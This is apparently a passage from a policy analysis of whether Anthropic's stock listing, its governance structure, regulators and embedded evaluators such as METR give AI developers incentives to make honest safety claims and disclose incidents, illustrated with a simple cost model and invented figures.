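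The listing-day promise sounds at least as strong as the old pledge but is harder to check. Outsiders can look for the particular safeguards named in a pledge, but Anthropic's managers judge for themselves whether they are confident. The company can therefore defend the quick release of a powerful model by saying that it soon became confident. METR could make the promise easier to test by reporting whether Anthropic's internal evidence justified its confidence and whether the company overruled staff who disagreed.

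### What a stock market listing changes

A listing exposes Anthropic to new forms of scrutiny. Shareholders can sue if it misleads them about something important to the value of their shares, and a safety failure that stopped a product or brought a large fine could qualify. Marquis and Toffel found that companies with a foreign listing disclosed environmental damage less selectively, although those companies were also listed at home. Financial analysts have also begun to cover Anthropic. The Tech Portal reports that Morningstar estimates a fair value of $92 a share and Melius Research has a two-year target of $155.

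Analysts will probably check Anthropic's financial claims more closely than its safety claims, just as they seldom asked other companies about the environment. They might examine a safety claim if it affected profits. For example, an analyst could ask whether an unresolved safety problem would delay the next model, since a delay would lower her revenue forecast. She would have less reason to ask whether an evaluator had access to internal messages.

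The same forecasts could make a pause more expensive. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million. It had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months, an average of about $5.8 billion a month, and a pause in training wouldn't cancel those commitments. But the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could afford to wait for some time.

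In the earlier model of a firm's choice, these commitments raise the cost of making the claim true (C). A listing may also raise the expected loss from exposure (pL), because shareholders can sue and the company must publish more about its finances. The listing would make safety claims more honest only if that increase exceeded the added cost of slowing down.

Anthropic's structure should weaken the pressure from shareholders. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders can't remove the managers for missing a forecast, which would make it easier for sincere managers to pause development or resist pressure to cut corners. But shareholders also can't remove managers for breaking a safety promise or misleading the public.

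Managers may still care about the share price even if they can't lose a vote. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling all their shares, and the co-founders up to 365. Bad news about safety during that period could reduce their wealth, so it would be a good time for outsiders to compare the company's announcements with METR's findings.

Safety claims by several frontier developers, including Anthropic, now reach stock market investors. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, listed in June, and Google and Meta have faced scrutiny from analysts and obligations under securities law for years. Google's and Meta's safety rankings are still not uniformly good, so a listing alone is unlikely to keep OpenAI's or Anthropic's claims accurate.

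### Whether developers can stay silent

A developer that discovers an incident must decide whether to disclose it. Let D be the cost of disclosing it voluntarily, L the loss if somebody else reveals it, and s the chance that somebody does. If the company cares only about these costs, it discloses when

D < sL

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would lose 10 by disclosing an incident and 25 if it hid the incident and was found out. It should disclose when the chance of discovery is above 0.4, so its decision might vary with the kind of incident.

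| Situation | D | s | sL | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside victim knows about the incident | 10 | 0.9 | 22.5 | Disclose |
| The incident stays inside the company | 10 | 0.1 | 2.5 | Stay silent |
| The same, with embedded evaluators | 10 | 0.5 | 12.5 | Disclose |
| The same, but disclosure leads to lawsuits | 15 | 0.5 | 12.5 | Stay silent |

The last row describes a real risk in California's approach. The state's complaint uses OpenAI's publications against it, including its October disclosure of monitoring weaknesses and a later research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Citing this evidence is reasonable if the company had promised the public something better. But other developers may conclude that publishing such findings helps prosecutors, and publish fewer of them. California's courts might punish a firm for admitting a failure, which activists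 in Lyon and Maxwell's model don't do.

Regulators could reduce this problem by treating a prompt admission more leniently than a concealed failure, which would lower D compared with L. They could also demand the same information from every developer. California's subpoena applies to OpenAI, so it presses one company to disclose information while its rivals can still decide how much to reveal. The federal investigation covers more companies, but its findings may not become public.

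Embedded evaluators address nondisclosure more directly because they don't have to wait for a company to make a claim. METR can publish a risk that Anthropic has never mentioned, and Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But evaluators can do this only at developers that have invited them in, and Anthropic and OpenAI are among the most visible in the industry. A lesser-known developer without such an arrangement can keep its incidents to itself unless a victim, an employee or a regulator finds out.
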